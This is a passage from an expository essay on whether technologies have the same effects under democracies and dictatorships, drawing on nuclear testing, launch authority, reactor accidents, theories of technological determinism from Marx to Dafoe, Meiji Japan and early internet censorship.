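Americans could at least sue their government, although they rarely won anything. Utah ranchers sued over dead sheep in the 1950s and lost. In 1984 a federal judge ruled for ten people who had developed cancer or lost relatives to it, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law shields the government's policy decisions from such suits. Hanford's neighbours sued the companies that had run the plant, and the last of their cases ended in 2015. Pressure on Congress finally brought large payments. A 1990 law offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and developed certain cancers, and Congress doubled the sum in 2025. By 2024 payments under the law, including those to uranium miners and test-site workers, had passed $2.6 billion.

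Kazakhs had no such options until Mikhail Gorbachev loosened controls on speech in the late 1980s. They then acted much faster than the Americans had. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from an underground test, and within weeks the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the protest movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with campaigners in the United States. The last test was that October, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991. Russia and Kazakhstan passed compensation laws in the early 1990s, though the payments were small.

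This is close to an ideal comparison because the regime changed while the technology stayed in place. There were no mass protests during forty years of testing, but after a few years of freer speech, protests helped close the site. However, the Cold War was ending at the same time, and the movement also drew on Kazakh nationalism. The American record is another reason to limit the credit given to democracy. Elections and courts helped victims get some redress, but for decades they did little to prevent the exposure because voters and judges did not know about it.

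### Who can order a launch

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no further atomic bomb be dropped without his express authority. American presidents have kept that power ever since. The president alone can order a nuclear attack, and no law requires the agreement of Congress, the courts or the defence secretary. The officers who receive the order check that it comes from the president, but their procedures do not allow them to veto it.

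Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this arrangement is incompatible with democracy. She says the American constitution restrains war in two ways. It requires Congress to debate and declare war, and it spreads arms among the population, so that a government can fight only if a great many citizens agree to carry weapons. A nuclear attack needs neither a debate nor an army. One person can kill millions with the help of a few crews, so the public cannot withhold its consent. Scarry concludes that a country must give up either nuclear weapons or self-government.

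Other scholars see the same arrangement as a success for democracy. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) about civilian control of nuclear weapons, describes the dilemma that the weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Giving the decision to the president keeps it away from generals, whom nobody elected. Some commanders did hold this power in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower secretly authorised them to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that the president also depends on others more than critics suppose. A president woken by warning of an attack may have only minutes to decide, but one who wanted to start a nuclear war unprompted would have to involve many advisers and officers. A retired commander of America's nuclear forces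 told the same hearing that officers may refuse an illegal order.

Feaver's distinction also weakens his side's case. The need for speed justifies a single decision-maker when enemy missiles may be half an hour away, but not for a first strike. Congress could require its own consent for a first strike without slowing retaliation. The bomb therefore creates strong pressure to let one person decide on retaliation, but the United States has chosen to let one person decide on a first strike too.

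Even the need for quick nuclear decisions has a political history. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and urged a rapid buildup to catch up. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a secret estimate in 1961 found that the Soviets had four of these missiles and the United States about forty. The American buildup hastened the point at which presidents had only minutes to decide, though the Soviet buildup would probably have led there eventually.

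Launch authority does not closely match regime type either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, compared countries' launch procedures in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). Russia's procedure appears to involve the defence minister and the chief of the general staff as well as the president, and Pakistan's gives the decision to a council of ministers and officers. In Britain the prime minister decides alone. On paper, some of the least democratic nuclear states spread this power more widely than the United States does, though formal rules may matter little where the leader can dismiss or imprison everyone else who has a say.

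### Which regimes seek the bomb

For years researchers found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to pursue nuclear weapons. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the army, the party and the state, are much more likely to do so than other dictatorships. These leaders fear that foreign powers will overthrow them, which makes a bomb attractive, and nobody at home can tell them that it costs too much.

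In a draft of their article, Way and Weeks (2012) identified personalist regimes by scoring dictatorships on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. On this measure Stalin and Mao led personalist regimes and Khrushchev did not. Personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4% of the years studied, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. Using another source's dates for weapons programmes, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. After adjustment for wealth, military capability and the number of neighbouring states, the odds of pursuing the bomb were about five or six times higher for personalist regimes.

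These are the odds of trying to build nuclear weapons, not of succeeding, and few countries have ever tried. A handful of long, unsuccessful programmes could inflate the result, so Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, and the link held each time. Braut-Hegghammer points out in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that some dictators got the bomb while others failed spectacularly. Hitler's dictatorship was about as personal as any, yet he chose not to rush to build a bomb, and an elected government built the first one. Still, the finding complicates any comparison of how regimes behave once they have nuclear weapons, because the regimes that seek them are not a random sample.

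### Heat that no government can switch off

A nuclear reactor uses fission to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the fission within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. They cannot stop the heat. Fission leaves behind unstable atoms that go on decaying for years, and each decay releases energy. A standard approximation gives this decay heat as a share of the reactor's full power:

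P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. Suppose a core that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, has run for a year, or 31.5 million seconds. An hour after shutdown, t is 3,600, so the terms in brackets are 0.194 and 0.032. Their difference, multiplied by 0.066, is 0.0107, or about 1.1% of full power.

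| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 megawatts |

More detailed calculations give a figure closer to 40 megawatts after an hour. Even the 14 megawatts that remain after a day could boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel overheats and melts. This is the clearest example in nuclear history of a technology having the same effect under any regime, since nothing in the formula depends on the regime. But a regime can influence how well the plant is designed, whether the backup pumps work, and whether the operators know what can go wrong.

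### Chernobyl's design and the accident before it

Chernobyl used the RBMK, a reactor type that only the Soviet Union built. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so most reactors use a material called a moderator to slow neutrons down. In most Western power reactors, the cooling water is also the moderator. If it boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction dies down. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water mainly cools the fuel but also absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer of them, so the reaction speeds up and produces more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (the voids are steam bubbles).

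The control rods also had a flaw. Their lower sections were graphite, so when operators inserted fully raised rods, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. As a result, an emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power for a few seconds.

In November 1975 a power surge ruptured a fuel channel in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and released radioactivity. The investigation revealed how unstable the design could be, but the authorities kept the accident secret and did not properly pass its lessons on to crews at other plants. Tests in 1983 exposed the fault in the control rods, but again the designers did not correct it.

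On 26 April 1986 the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a safety test to see whether a turbine that was spinning down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They broke several rules and ran the reactor at very low power with nearly all the control rods out, the condition in which it was least stable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. At an international meeting that August, Soviet officials blamed the operators. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier report and put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to share what earlier incidents had revealed.

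The secrecy was typical of the Soviet system, but operators elsewhere have also lacked vital warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a power station in Ohio, and confused operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Engineers who understood the danger wrote memos about it, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made the same mistake eighteen months later. The information got lost between a manufacturer, a regulator and several electricity companies, even though nobody had classified it.

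### Four accidents

The table compares four well-known accidents and lists how much iodine-131 each released. Iodine-131 gets into milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children.

| Accident | Cause | Iodine-131 released, in curies | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | Fire in an air-cooled reactor that made plutonium for bombs | 20,000–50,000 | Officials banned local milk within days, but the prime minister withheld the full inquiry report, which came out in 1988 |
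| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Stuck valve, after which operators cut back the cooling | About 15 | The company played down the accident at first; a presidential commission published its findings within seven months |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Power surge in an unstable design during a test | About 48 million | Officials told residents after 36 hours and the public after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout |
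| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems | 3–14 million | The company avoided the word "meltdown" for two months; a parliamentary inquiry published a harsh report in 2012 |

The third row can't show whether dictatorship causes the worst accidents. It has only one dictatorship and three democracies, so anything peculiar to Chernobyl looks like an effect of the regime. The reactors also differed in purpose, design and age, and only Fukushima's faced a tsunami. Counting accidents doesn't settle the question either, because most reactors were in democracies. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) counts 294 of the world's 363 reactors in democracies in 1985. Secrecy also distorts the sample. The explosion at Mayak happened eleven days before the Windscale fire and contaminated far more land, yet for decades any list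 compiled from official announcements would have left it out.

We learn more from the details of each accident than from comparing totals. At Windscale, Harold Macmillan's government hid the full report because it feared losing American nuclear cooperation, but it still poured away milk from about 200 square miles. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials were much slower to stop children drinking contaminated milk, and several thousand people who had been exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. Many of them would probably have avoided it if the government had acted as fast as Britain's. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports no detectable health effects from Three Mile Island, where a strong containment building held in nearly all the iodine. RBMKs, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, had no such building around the whole reactor.

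Fukushima shows that a democracy can fail badly at nuclear safety. The reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami flooded the backup generators, and decay heat melted three cores. Tepco, the operator, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres but had not acted on it. The parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulator and the government. Officials also held back forecasts of where the radiation would spread, and some families fled into its path. Japan had a free press and real elections throughout, but it lacked a regulator independent of the industry, which democracy scores do not measure.

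### Which countries build reactors

Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020), in *Democratic quality and nuclear power*, studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2017 and found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear energy and that countries with nuclear warheads were more likely to keep using it. In a companion study, *Nuclear Power Worldwide*, an overlapping team (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) looked at 177 countries in 2017. Their estimates imply that the odds of a country being a potential newcomer to nuclear power, rather than having no such plans, were about one-twelfth as high with full political freedom as with none. Among the 31 countries that already ran reactors, the link with freedom was in the opposite direction and not statistically significant.

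The finding about newcomers is weaker than it sounds. A country counted as a potential newcomer if it had signed a single cooperation agreement, and of the 37 that qualified, only four were building reactors. Three of those, Belarus, Turkey and Bangladesh, were buying them from Russia, largely with Russian money. Galton's problem arises again here, because the three countries shared a supplier and their purchases may reflect Russian foreign policy more than what undemocratic governments want.

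Makarin and colleagues use a stronger design, comparing how different regimes reacted to the same shock, the Chernobyl accident. They treat it as a natural experiment because governments elsewhere did not choose its timing. Among countries that built reactors at some point, they compare 15 that were democracies in 1985 with 19 that were not. After the accident, the number of reactors added each year fell by about 1.2 per country in the democracies and by about 0.3 in the others, after adjusting for income. In the United States, politicians who received money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against it.

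Makarin and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the timing of the decline in construction raises some doubt about them. Sorge and colleagues note that new construction projects had been declining since 1975, before Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Reactors take years to build, so those begun in the early 1970s were still opening in the mid-1980s, and the democracies' boom would have faded soon afterwards anyway. Building fewer plants did not necessarily make people safer, either. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that construction delays in democracies kept older, less safe plants running for longer.

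Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Taiwan's authoritarian government expanded nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, when local opponents had little influence. As the country became democratic, opposition to reactors merged with opposition to the old regime, and the Democratic Progressive Party adopted both causes. After winning the presidency in 2016, the party committed to a phaseout, and the last reactor closed in 2025. South Korea also built its first reactors under authoritarian rule and became a democracy at about the same time as Taiwan, but it kept building them, and in 2009 it won the contract to supply reactors to the United Arab Emirates.

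## The dispute between determinism and social shaping, 1962 to 2015

Only some effects of radio and nuclear technology depended on the regime. Between 1962 and 2015, historians, philosophers and social scientists developed general theories about which effects of a technology depend on the regime. They disagreed mostly about how much choice a technology leaves people and at what stage people lose that choice.

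### The hand-mill and the stirrup

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. On this view, people have to produce things to live, and each way of producing them requires a certain organisation of work. Whoever controls the work then comes to control society. Scholars still argue over whether Marx meant the remark as a general law.

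The American historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). A rider without stirrups who hit an enemy with a lance at full gallop risked knocking himself off his horse. Stirrups and a high saddle held him in place, so he could clamp the lance under his arm and put the horse's weight behind it. White argued that the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, acquired stirrups in the early eighth century, and that their leader Charles Martel saw how to use them. Warhorses and armour were very expensive, so Martel took land from the Church and gave it to men who promised to fight for him on horseback. In White's account, feudalism grew out of this exchange of land for service.

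*The Great Stirrup Controversy* recounts that the historian Peter Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism". In a joint review in 1963, Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected that the evidence was thin and that not all peoples with stirrups became feudal. The Avars, horsemen from the steppe, brought stirrups to Europe in the sixth century without creating manors or knights. Byzantine cavalry used them by about 600, in an empire that still taxed its subjects and paid its soldiers. White attributed one society's later development to stirrups, but the other cases suggest that their effect depended on how a society already raised its armies.

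White had partly anticipated this. A new device, he wrote, "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". The Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but went on fighting on foot, and he thought this contributed to their defeat at Hastings in 1066, where the Normans fought partly on horseback. His argument differs from Marx's in that a society can ignore the stirrup, but only until a neighbour that has made better use of it invades. Hastings is weak evidence for this, since the English infantry held their hill for most of the day.

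The dates are also a problem for White's argument. Bernard Bachrach argued that Martel's armies made little use of stirrups. By 1967, archaeologists had excavated 704 eighth-century men's graves in Germany, and only 13 contained stirrups. An essay from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) calls Bachrach's attack particularly destructive, but also ranks White's book among the most careful determinist arguments.

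### A fixed order of invention

*Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) split Marx's remark into the questions of whether technologies must arrive in a certain order and whether each brings a certain kind of society.

He thought technologies developed in a roughly fixed order, so no society could reach the steam-mill without first passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. As evidence, he noted that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that experts can predict its general direction decades in advance. He explained the order by arguing that people cannot build what nobody yet understands or what their industries cannot make. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam-powered toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders with closely fitting pistons, which even James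 Watt struggled to get in the eighteenth century.

Simultaneous discovery is the best-known of these arguments. *Progression of the Inevitable* names five inventors of the electric telegraph and three men besides Louis Daguerre who independently found a way to take photographs. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. But Galton's problem applies to inventors too, because five people who all know about batteries and electromagnets and have read much the same journals are not five independent cases.

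The Americas provide a better test of Heilbroner's claim that technologies appear in a fixed order, because their peoples developed separately from the rest of the world for more than ten thousand years. They too invented farming, then cities, and in Mesoamerica writing, which supports the claim. Yet Mesoamericans built great cities without iron, and they put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. The order seems to hold only where one technology needs another.

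The stirrup is another counterexample. The first cavalrymen knew enough to make one, but riders went without a proper pair for more than a thousand years. Heilbroner's two constraints determine how early people could invent something, but they may actually invent it much later. Still, when many people are working on the same problem, as physicists were with fission in 1939, one developer's refusal to build a technology is unlikely to delay it for long.

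On the second question Heilbroner was more cautious. A steam-driven factory needs workers who arrive on time and managers who coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union had much the same factories as the United States and a very different political system, so he suggested that Marx should have said "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He predicted that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but would not predict whether it would bring capitalists or commissars. The similarity between Richland and Ozersk, the two plutonium towns, fits this pattern.

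Heilbroner quotes a warning to engineers not to credit the typewriter with bringing women into offices, because Japan also had women office workers but hardly any typewriters. He also observes that determinism seems most plausible in market economies that change fast and have weak controls on technology, because firms there must adopt new machines or fail. That suggests the pressure to adopt machines comes more from competition than from the machines themselves.

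### Bridges, harvesters and bombs

Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that technologies can be political in two ways. Some technologies settle a dispute within a community through their design. Others require, or at least suit, a particular form of authority, however people design them.

Winner's most famous example of a design that settled a dispute is the low bridges on Long Island. Robert Moses, the official who built the island's parkways from the 1920s, supposedly ordered bridges too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who seldom owned cars, could not easily get to Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

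In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found that the story rested on two conversations that Caro reported decades after the event, one of them with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. American parkways already excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses however high he built the bridges. A railway and ordinary roads also served the island. Joerges concluded that built things get their power mainly from rules about who may use them, and seldom from their shape.

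The planning historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges. He found an average clearance of 2.73 metres on Moses's parkway, compared with 2.94 to 3.13 metres on three similar parkways nearby (quoted in Braverman, *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, 2017). Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth. But the historian Peter Shulman objects in *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges* (2024) that a modern bus is about 3 metres tall, so it would barely fit even under the higher bridges.

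Moses may well have meant the bridges to exclude people, but they probably stopped few buses that the rules did not already stop. The case still shows that a structure is harder to change than a rule. A later government can repeal a ban on buses in a day, but raising twenty bridges takes years and a great deal of money, so a design can outlast the regime that chose it.

Winner's better example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. This happened because the university had worked on a problem that mattered to large farmers, and it required no plot against small ones.

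The atomic bomb was Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a form of authority, because he thought only a strict chain of command could keep it safe. He distinguished authority inside a technical system from authority in the society around it, and worried that the first would spread to the second. That is the weak step in his argument, because republics and monarchies have both run large navies even though every ship has a captain. Nuclear states have also had some choice about authority inside the system, and have written quite different rules about who can order a launch.

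### Bicycles and power grids

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker started with the period before a design exists. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they used the history of the bicycle to argue that social groups decide what counts as a working machine. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had pedals on a huge front wheel, which made it fast and easy to fall from. Athletic young men liked the danger, but many women and older men could not use the bicycle at all. Pinch and Bijker concluded that these groups were in effect judging two different machines, one manly and one unsafe.

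Inventors tried many bicycle designs. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders with air tyres began to beat them. The tyre became a solution to a different problem, speed, and by 1898 the low bicycle with a chain and air tyres had become the standard. Pinch and Bijker call this settling of an argument "closure".

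Their history disproves the idea that the modern bicycle was simply the obvious next step, but it weakens determinism less than it seems to. Races settled the argument about tyres, and racers who refuse a faster machine are at a disadvantage. Much the same bicycle then spread around the world, under both elected governments and dictatorships. Winner complained in a later essay that such studies explain where technologies come from but neglect their later effects on people, especially those who had no say in the design.

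The historian Thomas Hughes tried to combine the two approaches. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared the growth of electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London. One company came to supply Chicago. In London, local authorities guarded their control and Parliament supported them, so just before the First World War the city had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. The generators were similar, and politics accounted for much of the difference.

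Hughes also argued that systems gain "momentum" as they grow. People can still choose how a young system develops because little depends on it yet. A large system is harder to change because it has expensive equipment, trained staff and customers who have bought compatible machines. In a 1969 essay, Hughes had described how the German chemical company IG Farben invested heavily in making petrol from coal, only for cheap oil to make the process unprofitable. In December 1933 Hitler's government, which wanted a domestic supply of fuel, guaranteed the company a price for this petrol. Hughes thought the company's commitment to the process had helped draw it toward the Nazis.

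The idea of momentum fits the centralised radio organisation that Hitler inherited, but not the speed with which he changed its programmes. The person in charge can change the content almost at once, even though equipment and institutions change slowly.

### Dafoe's family of claims

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later founded a research centre on AI governance, tried to improve determinism's reputation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He observes that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, and proposes using it instead for claims that give more weight than usual to either of two tendencies: that technology develops with some independence from what people want, and that it shapes society. A person can accept one without the other. Heilbroner's claim that technologies develop in a fixed order is an example of the first, and White's argument about the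 stirrup is an example of the second.

Dafoe argues that some of the dispute comes from different meanings of "technology". If a railway is just track and engines, researchers can investigate whether it requires timetables and managers. But it has managers by definition if "railway" means the whole organisation. The claim that society shapes the railway also becomes trivial, because the railway already includes part of society.

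The members of this family differ in who loses control and to whom. When a design is biased, users lose control to its designers, as small tomato growers did. When a system has momentum, people living now lose control to the earlier generations who built it. When consequences are unintended, nobody chose the result. The most deterministic possibility is that even presidents and company directors have no real choice, because anyone who chose differently would soon lose power to somebody who did not.

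Dafoe then argues that determinists and social constructivists (such as Pinch and Bijker) can both be right, mainly because they study different scales. In the 1880s nobody could be sure which bicycle would win, and small groups of riders and makers affected the outcome. Over a century, though, almost every industrial country acquired cheap bicycles. Similarly, which rifle an army bought in a given year might depend on a smuggler or a minister's cousin, but by 1900 no major power still relied on muskets.

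This pattern may instead come from how historians work. The historian Thomas Misa noticed in 1988 that authors who cover long periods tend to give machines a large causal role, while those who study one firm or town tend not to. A history of five centuries has no room for the designs that failed, so its author may mistake the surviving designs for inevitable ones. The difference of scale is more than a habit of historians only if something actually makes large-scale outcomes converge.

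Dafoe's answer is military and economic competition, and he calls the theory "military–economic adaptationism". Some combinations of technology and social organisation produce more wealth or force than others. Governments that lack them must copy their rivals or risk losing trade, land or independence. As this competition continues, the surviving states come to resemble one another in whatever helps them win, even if no government wanted that result. William McNeill had made a related argument in *The Pursuit of Power*, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) summarises as the claim that competition and military force together greatly accelerated technical development after about 1500.

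Dafoe treats this as one case of a broader theory in which other influences, such as the preferences of consumers, churches and voters, also determine which technologies survive. Competition leads to determinism only when it is strong enough to override these influences.

A standard formula from population biology shows how much the strength matters:

odds after n years = odds at the start × (1 + s)ⁿ

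The odds are the share of the world's resources held by states that adopt a technology, divided by the share held by states that refuse it. The variable s measures how fast these odds grow each year through conquest, trade or faster economic growth. If adopters start with 10% of resources, their odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, before they hold 90%.

| Yearly advantage, s (invented) | Time for adopters to go from 10% to 90% |
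|---|---|
| 20% | 24 years |
| 2% | 222 years |
| 0.1% | about 4,400 years |

A technology that decides wars can therefore become dominant within a generation, while societies can ignore one that helps only slightly for longer than most states last. The formula leaves out imitation, which can make adoption much faster because a frightened government may copy its rival before losing anything.

### Japan after 1853

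This mechanism is easy to see in Japan because its rulers had largely kept out of the competition. The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had restricted foreign trade since the 1630s, mostly to Chinese and Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. They fought no major war for more than two centuries, and most Japanese guns in 1850 were still matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned around 1700.

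The first pressure came from news that British steamships had helped to defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–1842. Japanese officials heard this through Nagasaki, and in 1842 they relaxed a standing order to fire on foreign ships.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into the bay below Edo with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded a treaty. The shogun's government had no fleet that could stop him, and Edo depended on food shipped by sea. Perry returned with more ships in early 1854, and Japan agreed to open two ports. Treaties in 1858 opened more ports, fixed low tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

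Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful domains in the south-west, tried to resist. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a British, French, Dutch and American fleet destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns in 1864. The leaders of both domains responded by buying Western rifles and ships. Chōshū's modernised troops defeated the shogun's much larger army in 1866, and an alliance led by the two domains overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

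The new government abolished the domains in 1871, opened its first railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. By 1876 it had ended the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warriors who had put it in power. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, an army of conscripts beat them. In 1895 Japan won a war against China and took Taiwan.

Competition removed Japan's shogunate and then the samurai as a class, but the country survived by changing its regime. Many of the men who seized power had rallied supporters with the slogan "expel the barbarians", yet they adopted foreign technology faster than the government they had overthrown for being too weak. Their goals in 1860 were a poor guide to their actions in 1870, much as Dafoe's theory predicts.

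But military rivalry did not settle who should control the state. Prussia was a monarchy and France became a republic in 1870, yet both had rifles, railways and conscripts. Military pressure pushed Japan's leaders to build an effective central state, but they could copy either country, and their constitution of 1889 borrowed heavily from Prussia's.

### Refusals and survivals

China faced the same powers and reacted very differently. A British firm opened a railway near Shanghai in 1876, and the next year the authorities bought it and tore it up. By 1894 Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of track and China had a few hundred. China suffered heavily, with defeats in 1842, 1860 and 1895, but the Qing dynasty lasted until 1912, seventy years after the first defeat.

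Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why two threatened states responded so differently, when the usual theory predicts that both would strengthen themselves. Their title suggests that the ruling elite's beliefs are part of the explanation. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng emphasise geography, arguing that foreign threats pushed a small country like Japan toward centralisation but made conflicting demands on a large one, which had to defend distant frontiers as well as its coast. They think technology, trade and population cannot explain the divergence without geopolitics. Size also made failure slower. A small state may not survive one lost war, but China lost several, and foreign rivals were wary of letting any one power take the whole country.

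One well-known case of a society refusing a technology is doubtful. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin claimed that Tokugawa Japan deliberately abandoned firearms and went back to swords. According to a review by the historian Conrad Totman, which Joerges cites, the Japanese neither intended this nor did it. They kept their guns but, with nobody to fight, had little reason to improve them. Totman's account fits Dafoe's argument better than Perrin's does, since Dafoe would expect weapons development to slow when competition stops.

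Printing is a more convincing example. Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from the 1490s, but nobody printed books there in Ottoman Turkish until the 1720s. Historians disagree about whether the sultans prevented it or readers preferred manuscripts. Either way, the empire remained a great power for most of that time. Printing probably brought large benefits in the long run, but it did not help an army win its next campaign, so doing without it did little immediate harm.

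Nuclear weapons are harder for the theory to explain. Few technologies give a state more destructive power, yet most states do without them. Germany and Japan could build them and have not, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Allies protect some of these countries, and conquest has become rare. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that ceased to exist between 1816 and 2000, about three-quarters of them by force. Very few of those taken by force fell after 1945. Governments have more freedom to refuse a weapon if refusing no longer gets their country conquered.

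Korea shows how far societies can diverge even under intense military rivalry. Since 1953 the two halves of the peninsula have faced each other with conscript armies, artillery and heavy industry. South Korea became a rich democracy, while North Korea is still a poor hereditary dictatorship. As expected, competition has hurt the North economically, but Chinese support and later its own nuclear weapons have helped its regime survive.

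These cases show how Dafoe's argument can be made to fit any outcome, since anyone can say that competition was strong when a state adopted a technology and weak when it refused. The theory can be tested only if researchers measure competition separately, for instance by counting a state's hostile neighbours and recent wars before they look at what it adopted.

### One railway under two regimes

If an elected government and a junta each built a national railway with the same engines and track, the theories would predict different results, and each theory could turn out to be wrong.

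| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marx's remark, taken literally | Same effect, even on politics: the same class ends up ruling both countries | Decades later, different classes still rule |
| Heilbroner | Same effect on work: both get engineers, timetables and managers; no prediction about who governs | One country runs a busy network without managers |
| Winner, on biased designs | Effects follow the design, and persist if the other regime takes over the line | A new government reverses the effects just by changing the rules |
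| Pinch and Bijker | Different groups have influence, so the railways come to differ in routes, fares and purpose, and so do their effects | Countries with very different groups independently build and use railways in the same way |
| Hughes | The regime matters a great deal while the network is small and much less once it is large | A new regime quickly and cheaply rebuilds a large network |
| Dafoe | Same effect on military and economic strength where rivals threaten both countries; other effects can differ, and differ more as the threat fades | Threatened regimes ignore the railway's military uses for decades and lose nothing |

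Real railways offer partial checks. In 1914 republican France and imperial Germany both sent millions of soldiers to the front by train, on timetables their general staffs had prepared years in advance, as Dafoe would expect of two threatened rivals. The tsar's engineers chose a wide gauge for Russia's main lines in the 1840s. The Bolsheviks kept it after 1917, and democratic Estonia still uses it, as Hughes would have predicted. But the use of Estonia's railway has changed with the regime. Soviet officials used it to deport some 30,000 people in June 1941 and March 1949, and Estonians now take it to work.

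## The internet from the 1990s to 2026

Internet users can answer back, which Brecht complained in 1932 that radio listeners could not do, and in the 1990s many people expected this to weaken autocracies, regimes in which voters cannot remove the government. Ronald Reagan had predicted in June 1989 that "the David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. The American programmer John Gilmore said in 1993 that the net treats censorship as damage and routes around it. On 8 March 2000, in a speech arguing for China's entry into the World Trade Organization, President Bill Clinton wished China luck in cracking down on the internet and said it was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. According to CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China*, the speech was the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would eventually bring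 political change.

This forecast was determinist because it predicted the same effect on every autocracy, whatever its rulers did. Orwell's rule about weapons supported the same prediction, since computers and modems were cheap and almost anyone could use them.

A few researchers disagreed early. In *Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes*, Kalathil and Boas (2001) observed that political science offered little support for the popular view. They described how China and Cuba restricted access, filtered content and guided the network's growth to suit themselves. They expected such control to remain possible in the short to medium term and left the long term open. Their 2003 book, *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, extended the argument to eight countries. Evgeny Morozov went further in *The Net Delusion*, arguing that dictators could use the internet to spread propaganda and find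 their critics. His book came out in January 2011, the month protesters in Tunisia drove out their president.

### How a government controls the network

The internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks that pass on one another's data. They all use the same protocols, the public rules for exchanging data, most of which American researchers wrote with government money in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic technology therefore has the same developers everywhere, and only its deployers differ. A censor can work with these same protocols, because whoever runs the equipment can interfere at each step in loading a web page.

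| Step | Ordinary use | Use for censorship |
|---|---|---|
| The computer asks a directory for the site's numerical address | A school sends pupils who request a games site to a warning page | The internet provider returns a false address |
| Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach | An operator withdraws a route while it repairs a cable | A provider announces a route that leads nowhere, or withdraws every route |
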